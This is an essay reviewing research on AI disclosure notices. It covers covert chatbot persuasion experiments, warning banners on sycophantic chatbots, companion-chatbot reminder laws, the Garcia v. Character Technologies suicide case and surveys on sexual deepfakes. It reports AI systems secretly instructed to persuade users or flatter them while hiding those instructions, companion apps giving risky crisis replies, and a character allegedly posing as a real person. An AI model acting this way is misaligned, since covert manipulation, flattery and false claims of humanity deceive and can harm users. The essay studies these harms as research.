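If people resist once they know a chatbot's purpose, a company might persuade them more effectively by giving its assistant secret instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an assistant similar to the commercial ones and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

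Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. When they treated a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month as if it were on a ballot, the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

The covert assistant's effect was ten times weaker, but this can't be attributed to concealment alone because the two treatments also differed greatly in other ways. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the assistant mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to the site to encourage conversations about economics. When it did mention the subject, it devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Those words were also asides in a conversation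 about something else, while the open chatbot argued only about basic income. The researchers measured the open chatbot's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks before.

Exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who saw the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Whether the conversation focuses on the issue also seems to matter. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly instructed it to present a positive view of social media to half of them. The instruction moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert campaign on basic income.

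The covert campaign was not completely hidden either. Participants had consented to a study in which they might see persuasive information, which resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning. Those in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment therefore can't show how much a notice would have reduced the effect of either treatment. But it shows that a chatbot can change people's minds even when its aim is easy to see. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more likely than a neutral one to be trying to persuade them, and it still changed their views substantially.

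### Is open persuasion a harm?

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, half of the chatbot's effect remained when people were told its purpose. That half may not be a harm, because changing people's minds with evidence is an ordinary part of politics, teaching and science, and it is hard to see how it wrongs people who know the speaker's purpose. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the 12,681 claims in that experiment as accurate. Boissin and colleagues' chatbot made people less confident in conspiracy theories, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's corrected economic errors. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that cheap, skilful persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

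One reply is that accurate facts can still mislead if someone selects only those that support one side. The chatbots in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues' open chatbot moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it. If basic income is either a good idea or a bad one, the chatbot moved one of those groups in the wrong direction. A defender could answer that both groups heard arguments they had been neglecting, which is good for them whoever is right. That seems a good answer for a single conversation, after which people can look for the other side's case, but it is a worse one for a campaign that sends everybody the same side.

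In their 2025 study of 76,977 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, but that these instructions could also make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer model that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested stayed almost entirely accurate under the same instructions, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. However, people are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) between the proportion of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

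Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was mostly accurate, so the halved effect doesn't show that the intent disclosure helped anyone tell good arguments from bad ones. To test that, researchers would need to use the same disclosure with an accurate and an inaccurate chatbot and see whether it reduced the inaccurate one's influence more.

Critics also worry about scale. The 2026 study compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, without telling people which they were talking to. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received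 extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume, and an organisation with enough computing power could repeat it in millions of conversations at once. The companies that build the best models could also decide which positions those models will argue for.

Two findings make this less alarming. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. And only about 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform during the eight weeks were about the approaching midterm elections, whereas survey experiments pay people to have political conversations that most of them would never start. Even so, a small effect could matter in a close election, and campaigns can contact voters without waiting for them to start a conversation.

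Disclosure could address hidden sponsors more easily than the rest of the problem. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors, but it does not govern chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for rules on persuasive AI. Their own disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions but did not name an organisation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that naming an organisation users dislike could reduce persuasion further, though it could also lead them to reject a good argument because of who paid for it.

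Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose, and their results give that argument some practical support. People who learn that a speaker chose its facts to favour one side have good reason to give those facts less weight, even if they are all true. A chatbot that hides its purpose withholds that reason, so the influence it gains by hiding it involves a kind of deception, which disclosing its intent can prevent. The influence that remains after disclosure doesn't depend on that deception. If it is harmful, the harm comes from false or one-sided claims, or from how few organisations can make them at such a scale, and a better notice would not remove it.

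## Trials and cases of AI notices in advice and companionship

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice, or keep one as a companion, usually know it is a machine, so an AI-identity notice gives them no new information, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political persuasion. The chatbot can still harm them by flattering them into a mistake, such as refusing to apologise when they should. They may also come to depend on it emotionally. In the worst cases, it may encourage them to harm themselves, or respond badly when they mention thoughts of self-harm.

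### Harm without a deceived user

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. It reports that after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people sought its advice nearly as readily as that of close friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sycophancy in live conversations about people's own conflicts. On seven-point scales, it made participants rate themselves 1.06 points more in the right and 0.51 points less willing to make amends.

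*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a measurably flattering model still made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a correct answer, although making it more flattering weakened its tendency to make their choices more alike. Accuracy presumably improved because the model had information its users lacked. When someone asks about a quarrel with a friend, the model usually gets only one side of the story, so it has less to offer besides agreement.

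The evidence on dependence is mixed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial of 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and saw friends and family less. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, because the researchers had asked them to. The control group went about their normal lives, so some of the harm may have come from dwelling on personal problems every day, as one of the researchers suggests. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days.

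Averages can hide a minority who become strongly attached. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examined posts by users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the posts. Some users described addiction, or grief when they lost access to a character. People who post about an app are not typical of its users, so this doesn't show how common attachment is. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users in accounts relevant to teenagers felt guilty about leaving a chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. The paper also reports that knowing the chatbot was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

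A notice that the speaker is an AI does not fix bad responses in a crisis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

### Four banners on a flattering chatbot

The most direct test of notices against flattery is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The final sample was 2,610 people who had been in a dispute similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and to keep those instructions secret.

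Three groups each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation, and a fourth saw none. The plain notice read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning also identified the chatbot as an AI and said it might "validate you even when you are wrong." The third banner repeated that warning and added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations (*d*). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

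| Outcome | Plain AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
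| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but neither reliably changed what people thought of their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it.

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than *d* = 0.15 was too small to matter. They would conclude that a banner failed only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of that size. By this standard, the plain notice and the longest warning failed to improve people's willingness to make amends. The plain notice's result for people's belief that they were right is almost exactly at the cutoff. The other three results are inconclusive because the flattery warning could have had a worthwhile effect on either outcome, and the longest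 warning could have had one on people's belief that they were right.

The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longest warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The contrast is clearer for making amends, where the longest warning had almost no effect.

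Everyone in the trial talked to the flattering model, so we can't tell from the trial what share of the model's influence the warnings removed. We can make a rough guess from Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which flattery raised people's ratings of their own rightness by 1.06 points. Assuming those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the longest warning lowered them by about 0.14 points, or 13% of the increase from flattery. The far end of the confidence interval would be 28%. The warning may have done some good, but it probably left most of the effect in place.

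### Why flattery might survive a warning

One reason could be that the warnings described the chatbot and not the person's dispute. Someone who reads that a chatbot may agree with him "even when you are wrong" still has to work out whether he was wrong this time, and the chatbot has just spent eight replies giving him reasons to think he wasn't.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings, such as feeling understood. Their results fit this idea, because no banner made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. Second, people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Third, the warning may make people think they understand how the system works, and so rely on its advice more. The trial didn't test any of these explanations directly.

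The explanation about feelings draws on older research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. In their experiments, people read a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of fashion. The praise was plainly insincere and its motive obvious (HKUST, 2010). People who had unlimited time to answer questions about the store discounted the praise, but those who had only five seconds per question judged the store much more favourably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that the favourable first reaction remains alongside the corrected judgment.

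The first reaction also seemed to matter more after a delay. In another experiment, people chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Ibrahim and colleagues measured outcomes right after the chat, when a warning is still fresh, so the loss of trust they found could be smaller a few days later.

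The comparison is imperfect, though. In the leaflet experiments, flattery improved people's feelings towards the flatterer. In the chatbot trial, the warnings reduced trust in the chatbot, but people kept their favourable view of themselves. Chan and Sengupta's work shows that seeing through flattery doesn't cancel all its effects, but it doesn't explain why that self-view persisted.

Chan and Sengupta found that flattery had less effect on people who had first written about a good quality of their own. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, it had more effect on people who had written about something they wanted to change. People asking for advice after a quarrel may well be more like the second group.

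A more specific disclosure might also work better. The banners said that the chatbot "may" agree with people, although it had been instructed to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, the intent disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence quoted its actual instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test an equivalent banner, such as "This chatbot has been told to take your side." Such a banner would have limited practical use, however, because training alone can make commercial chatbots flatter people, which leaves the operator with no instruction to disclose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a view.

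### When knowing about the AI changes the relationship

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a supportive message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI.

This seems to conflict with the banner trial, in which the plain notice didn't make people feel any less understood. The results probably differ because people in that trial already knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice told them nothing new. When users think a person is replying, disclosure can reduce a real benefit. That drawback doesn't justify hiding the AI, since people may reasonably object to comfort that depends on a false belief.

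Knowing that a supportive message comes from an AI can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports an experiment in which 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about how it felt, then listened to a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but half were told it came from a coworker and half that it came from an AI. On five-point scales, the AI group was less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45), less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) and less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). A second experiment with 1,099 people showed the same pattern when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline.

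These two experiments took place in 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and concerned a minor, imagined humiliation. In a later experiment, people described their own bad encounters to a real human or a real AI. As in the earlier experiments, those who talked to the AI feared judgment less. But the human and the AI could also reply differently, which may explain some of the effect.

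These results suggest that people value machines for not judging them and other people for understanding them. An AI-identity notice makes it clear that no person is there to judge or understand the user, so its effect may depend on what the user wanted from the conversation. The same notice could relieve someone with an embarrassing problem and disappoint someone who is lonely.

In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked chatbot replies less, and had less confidence in them, when the replies included a disclaimer about being an AI. A company that wants people to enjoy its companion app therefore has a commercial reason to keep these disclaimers rare.

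### Reminder laws in California and New York

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, during continuing conversations, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have required a notice to every user at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that.

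The final version's general duty applies only when a notice would correct a mistake, so an adult who knows that her companion is software need not see one. Lawmakers seem to expect reminders to help even minors who already know this, and the advice to take a break could help them without changing what they believe. But because the reminders come every three hours, a boy who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might never see one.

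New York's law covers adults as well. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it requires a disclosure at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours during it. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, adds that users must also be told that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". A user may know that she is talking to software and still believe that it loves her, so the New York wording could give her information that "This chatbot is AI" would not.

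Both laws also impose duties that don't depend on anyone being deceived. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. People injured by a breach of California's law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

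From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report what happened after a three-hour reminder, so these reports will not show whether reminders reduce dependence.

### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, think repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could fail and might hurt some users. Their argument appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, and UW-Milwaukee summarises it in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They begin with several studies in which people became strongly attached to chatbots they knew were not human. If ignorance didn't cause the attachment, a reminder is unlikely to prevent it.

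Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also see two ways a reminder could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or gossip about them, and confiding strengthens attachment, so reminding them that it isn't human could deepen the dependence that lawmakers want to reduce. A lonely person may also be hurt to hear that the only companion who seems to care is not a person. In the most extreme cases, they fear, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

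If users already know that the chatbot is artificial, it isn't obvious why reminding them would upset them or encourage them to confide. The best explanation is probably that people can know something without thinking about it. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a letter addressed to him can still upset her. A reminder that the chatbot is artificial could likewise bring an unwelcome fact to mind at a bad moment.

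Raveendhran and Foulk's results support the claim that people fear judgment less from an AI, but they don't show that a reminder makes anyone confide more, or that such confiding leads to dependence. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found that a character's artificial nature pained some users. This supports the worry about distress, but not the claim that official reminders cause it.

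No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people who already use companion apps to receive reminders or not. The banner trial comes closest. It kept a plain notice on screen throughout, which neither helped nor visibly harmed people. But each person had only one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and an average across 2,610 people could easily miss serious harm to a few. A useful trial would follow users who are attached to their chatbots for weeks and measure their distress, how much they confide and how often they see other people. It could also compare New York's sentence about emotion with a plain notice that the chatbot is an AI and a suggestion to take a break.

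Until somebody runs a trial, the argument supports choosing the timing and wording of reminders carefully more than it supports abandoning them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. A notice during casual role-play carries much less risk than one that interrupts a user who has just said she feels alone.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

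The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint alleged that the product drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that it presented itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

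Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in October 2024 that the app displayed a disclaimer above every chat reminding users that "everything Characters say is made up!" This told users that the content was fiction, but it didn't plainly identify the speaker as an AI, since a human author could also make everything up. If a character insisted in the chat that it was a real person, as the complaint alleged, a child had to decide whether to believe the character or the disclaimer.

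Accounts differ on what the boy believed. Roose wrote that he knew the character wasn't a real person. The complaint alleged that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand this. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, apparently describing the same case, mentions a belief that the chatbot was real and states as fact that the chatbot encouraged his suicide. No court established either point. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

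How much a notice could have helped depends largely on whether the boy knew that the character was software, which is disputed. If he knew, the disclaimer gave him no new information, and a clearer one would probably have made little difference. If he didn't, a clear and repeated notice might have helped, at least if the character had stopped contradicting it. Either way, the company could have prevented sexual conversations with a child and responded to signs of crisis.

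A single case can show that an on-screen disclaimer doesn't guarantee safety, but not that the disclaimer failed to help other users or that the chatbot caused this death. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the boy without the chatbot or with a different notice. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

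## Surveys and interviews about sexual deepfakes

Telling people that a deepfake is fictional makes them think it less wrong, unless it is pornographic. People who appear in sexual deepfakes describe some harms that arise because others believe the pictures are real, such as trouble at work. They also describe distress that a label would probably not relieve, such as feeling violated.

### One label on two kinds of deepfake

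Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Participants thought nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes were extremely harmful, and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong to participants. Non-pornographic deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong if they were labelled as fictional, or if they did not show the person doing something defamatory, such as taking illegal drugs.

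Together, Kugler and Pace's two results suggest that deception is a large part of the objection to ordinary deepfakes and a small part of the objection to pornographic ones. Participants might have overlooked the labels on pornographic videos or assumed that somebody would soon crop them out. But labels on videos of drug use are just as easy to overlook or crop, and they made a large difference, so this probably doesn't explain why labels made little difference to pornographic videos. Results for non-pornographic videos alone would have suggested that people object to deepfakes in general because they deceive.

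The result about defamatory conduct supports this reading. People found a non-pornographic deepfake more acceptable if it was labelled fictional or if the person depicted did nothing disgraceful. Both changes protect her reputation, so damage to reputation seems to be much of what people disliked about those videos. A label that discloses only the use of AI would presumably do even less for pornography than "fictional" does, because "AI-generated" doesn't mean that the events never happened.

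One weakness is that the pornographic videos already seemed extremely harmful without a label. If someone would rate an unlabelled video 12 but the scale stops at 10, a label could lower her opinion to 10 without changing her answer. A measure with a higher maximum, such as the length of the prison sentence people would impose, might detect a reduction that a rating scale misses.

A more basic limit is that onlookers' judgments of wrongness do not measure harm. A burglar who drops the jewellery while escaping has done much the same wrong as one who gets away with it, but his victim loses less. Similarly, people could judge a labelled sexual deepfake just as wrong as an unlabelled one even if the label reduced the harm to the woman in it.

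### Comparisons with genuine images

In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace found that people judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading genuine intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Since genuine images deceive nobody, this result also suggests that deception is not people's main objection. Kugler and Pace concluded that American courts should treat bans on deepfake pornography like bans on sharing genuine intimate images, and leave other deepfakes to defamation law.

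A larger survey found a modest difference in the other direction. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Participants rated whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing genuine intimate content without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person. Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of her.

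The two surveys asked different questions, and people can consider two acts equally harmful but think one is less suitable for the police to handle. Secret filming also involves spying on someone, while making a deepfake from a public photograph does not. Only 28% of Umbach and colleagues' participants knew even a little about deepfake pornography before the survey described it. Still, their results are a reason not to claim that the public sees no difference between a real image and a fake one.

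Almost no participants agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without permission. In every country, average agreement was between 1.4 and 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Consent, bodies and reputations

Nobody seems to have repeated Kugler and Pace's comparison of labelled and unlabelled deepfakes. Later surveys have explored why people object to deepfakes. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The researchers varied the maker (a stranger or an intimate partner), the content (a sexual act, a sport or the participant saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each participant rated three of the 18 combinations.

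Only 32% of respondents found it unacceptable for a partner to make a fake video of them playing a sport for entertainment. But 82% found it unacceptable for a partner to make an equally false sexual video for sexual pleasure, and this was the most tolerated of the sexual scenarios.

Brigham and colleagues also asked about real intimate images. Of 154 people who had considered a partner making a sexual deepfake of them, 116 thought it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images with consent, but none thought the deepfake totally acceptable. The deepfake, unlike the real images, was made without their knowledge and agreement, so their answers fit Benn's argument that the wrong lies in making such a picture without consent. They can't have been objecting mainly to exposure or to falsehood, because a real image reveals far more than a fake one.

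Lack of consent was also the most common reason people gave for finding a video unacceptable, whatever it showed. For the sexual videos, some worried about their reputation, and one wrote that the video would "tarnish my image in the society". A few raised concerns about their bodies, including the participant whose words became the paper's title. A durable label could address much of the worry about reputation, but not the concerns about bodies.

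People were more lenient about viewing deepfakes than sharing them. In the typical scenario, about 94% found sharing the video unacceptable, but only 53% found it unacceptable for someone else to seek it out. Umbach and colleagues also found that viewing was the act people least wanted to make a crime. An earlier study by Fido and colleagues, summarised by Brigham and colleagues, found that people thought a deepfake less harmful if the maker kept it for his own sexual gratification than if he shared it. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the United States. They also describe judgments that vary with who the target is and how someone uses the content.

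### Who seems harmed

*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of a known fake. The researchers showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the UK and Australia one of six AI-generated nude images, and every participant knew that the image was artificial. They asked participants to imagine that someone had made it by downloading a clothed photograph from social media, running it through an "undressing" app and posting the result on the same platform, and then to rate how much this harmed the person pictured, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

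Average ratings were above 4 for both making and sharing the image. People who know that a picture is fake therefore still expect it to do serious harm. But Eaton and colleagues had no group that thought the picture was real, so their experiment can't show whether knowing it was fake lowered the ratings. Participants may also have assumed that other users of the platform would think the picture was real, so their ratings may include harm that a visible label could prevent.

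The ratings depended somewhat on who was in the picture. Participants thought sharing the image harmed women slightly more than men (4.22 against 4.07). American participants thought making it harmed a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11), a difference that did not appear in the other two countries. Male participants saw less harm than female participants, whoever the picture showed. The researchers described the same act each time, so these differences reflect the participants' views more than the harm. A court or platform that relied on public opinion to judge how serious a case was could easily underrate the harm to some victims.

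Participants also put some of the blame on the person in the picture, even though they had all read that this person had posted only a clothed photograph. On the same five-point scale, average blame for the sharing was 2.35 in the UK and Australia and 2.71 in the United States. These averages may overstate how much participants blamed the victim, because some people avoid the lowest point on any scale, but they were not close to that point, "not at all".

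### How many people are affected

In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 2.2% of adults (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%) said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them, shared it or threatened to share it. In the same survey, 1.8% admitted to doing one of these things to somebody else.

The true proportion could well be higher now. The 2.2% covers only videos, not still pictures from undressing apps, and people can't report fakes they don't know about. The tools have also become much easier to use since 2023. Many now need only one photograph and a few minutes, and people have used even a mainstream chatbot, Grok, to undress pictures of women and children. But the 2.2% could also be too high, because careless answers inflate estimates of anything rare. If one participant in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, nearly half of the reported cases would be false.

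In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) cite newer estimates for adults of 1.8% to 14.1%. Figures for young people vary even more. The child-safety organisation Thorn found that 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 had been targets of sexual deepfakes. In Steel's survey of people aged 13 to 17, 36.3% said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent, and 33.2% said that someone had shared such images.

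The age ranges differ too little to explain a sixfold difference. Flynn and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to differences in method and advise against direct comparison. Inconsistent terminology is part of the problem. According to a 2025 review, *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, researchers often count deepfakes together with photoshopped pictures or with intimate images in general. In a class of 25, even the lower figure would mean one or two pupils, and the higher would mean nine. The higher figure needs confirmation before anyone treats it as typical.

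It is also unclear how often men are targeted. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that 96% to 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of the people in those are women. But Brigham and colleagues point out that men were more likely than women to say they had been victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey. Another survey, described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, found that participants more often reported sharing sexual deepfakes of men (56%) than of women (41%). These figures may all be right, because websites that collect videos of actresses hold very different material from group chats among friends.

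In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 6.2% of participants had watched deepfake pornography of a celebrity and 2.9% had watched it of an ordinary person. In the survey PsyPost describes, 18% had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, including 29% of men and 8% of women. These viewers' main reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. People who look for deepfakes already know they are fake, so they would learn nothing from an AI label.

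### Harms that depend on being believed

Interviews can show how sexual deepfakes affect the people in them, which opinion surveys can't. In June 2024 Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targets and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share such images. They recruited both groups through a survey panel and gave them invented names. Eleven of the 15 targets were women. People who were barely affected may have had little reason to volunteer, and the worst affected may have been unwilling to talk. The interviews can show that certain harms happen and how they come about, but not how common they are.

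Several of those harms arose because someone believed the images were real, or might believe it. Someone put sexual deepfakes of a woman called Taylor on a fake page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had taken it for a "side hustle". Ashanti worried about what a prospective employer's background check might turn up. Kim, who works with children in a small community, feared that someone would report her as unsuitable.

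Others struggled to prove the images were fake. Stella dreaded having to convince a male police officer that the body in the pictures was not hers. The man who made them had sent them to her, insisted that she was the person in them, and told her that nobody else would know whether she was. Emilia found it emotionally hard that no one knew her photograph was fake.

Flynn and colleagues regard this burden of proof as one of the main harms that set sexual deepfakes apart from the sharing of genuine intimate images. It is also the harm disclosure is best suited to prevent. A visible label would have prevented the mistake Taylor's manager made. If the software had left a watermark and its developer had offered a public detector, Stella would have had evidence to show the police, even if the man had cropped out every visible label.

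Such help depends on the maker and his tools. Whoever set up Taylor's page was impersonating her, so he had a reason not to add a label that would expose the impersonation. A watermark requires only the developer's cooperation, but the developer of an app built for undressing photographs is unlikely to cooperate. If a detector finds no watermark, that doesn't prove a picture is genuine, though a sceptical employer might think it does.

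### Harms that may not depend on it

A sexual deepfake almost never deceives the person it depicts. Poppy knew that the images were not of her, but still felt violated, exposed and betrayed when she saw them. Stella became depressed, drank heavily and blamed herself. She said she felt less like a victim than like "part of it".

The interviewees also suffered from losing control of the images. Ashanti wanted to know that hers was completely gone, but nobody could promise her that once several people had received it. For Kim, not knowing who had a copy was as bad as the image itself. Zara described constant anxiety that someone might share such an image. A label does not help with any of this, because it does not delete copies or reveal who has them.

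Many of them withdrew from other people. Kim gave up social media and group chats, and became anxious about being in a room with others. Paige grew suspicious of why a partner would want a photograph of her. Stella now sends pictures only to close friends and family. Kim also received threats that people would come to her workplace, have her beaten up and kill her mother. People can send threats like these without believing a picture is real, although some may harass a woman because they think she posed for it.

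That uncertainty affects most of the list. Poppy may have felt exposed partly because she imagined strangers taking the images for real, and Kim might have gone out more if everyone in town had known they were fake. The activist Breeze Liu, whose account Stall quotes in a law journal, said her shame came from seeing the number of views and thinking about "how many people have violated you". She was counting viewers regardless of what they believed, which suggests a label would not have removed the shame. But she was not describing a labelled video, so even her account leaves this uncertain.

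Researchers can't ethically assign people to appear in sexual deepfakes, but they could ask a large number of targets whether viewers knew the images were fake, then compare how targets fared when viewers knew and when they didn't. The two groups would probably differ in other ways too. For example, an ex-boyfriend trying to ruin a woman's career has good reason to hide that the images are fake, while a stranger on a forum may say so openly. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing targets whose deepfakes had similar makers and audiences, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

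### The people who make them

The makers' accounts help explain why labels might not deter them. According to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, many said that a key motive was praise from their peers for their skill in making realistic fake images. Peers can admire that skill only if they know the images are fake, so a label would not reveal anything these makers wanted to hide. A large label across the image might still spoil some of their satisfaction.

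Most of them also played down the harm. Louis described it to Flynn and colleagues as "just a bit of banter" in which no one would get hurt. John said he and his friends hadn't cared about the woman's side because they assumed the images would never reach her. People who share real intimate images give similar reasons. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a 2025 article on motives, cites American research in which people who had shared such images mentioned doing it "for the upvotes" or for fun with a friend.

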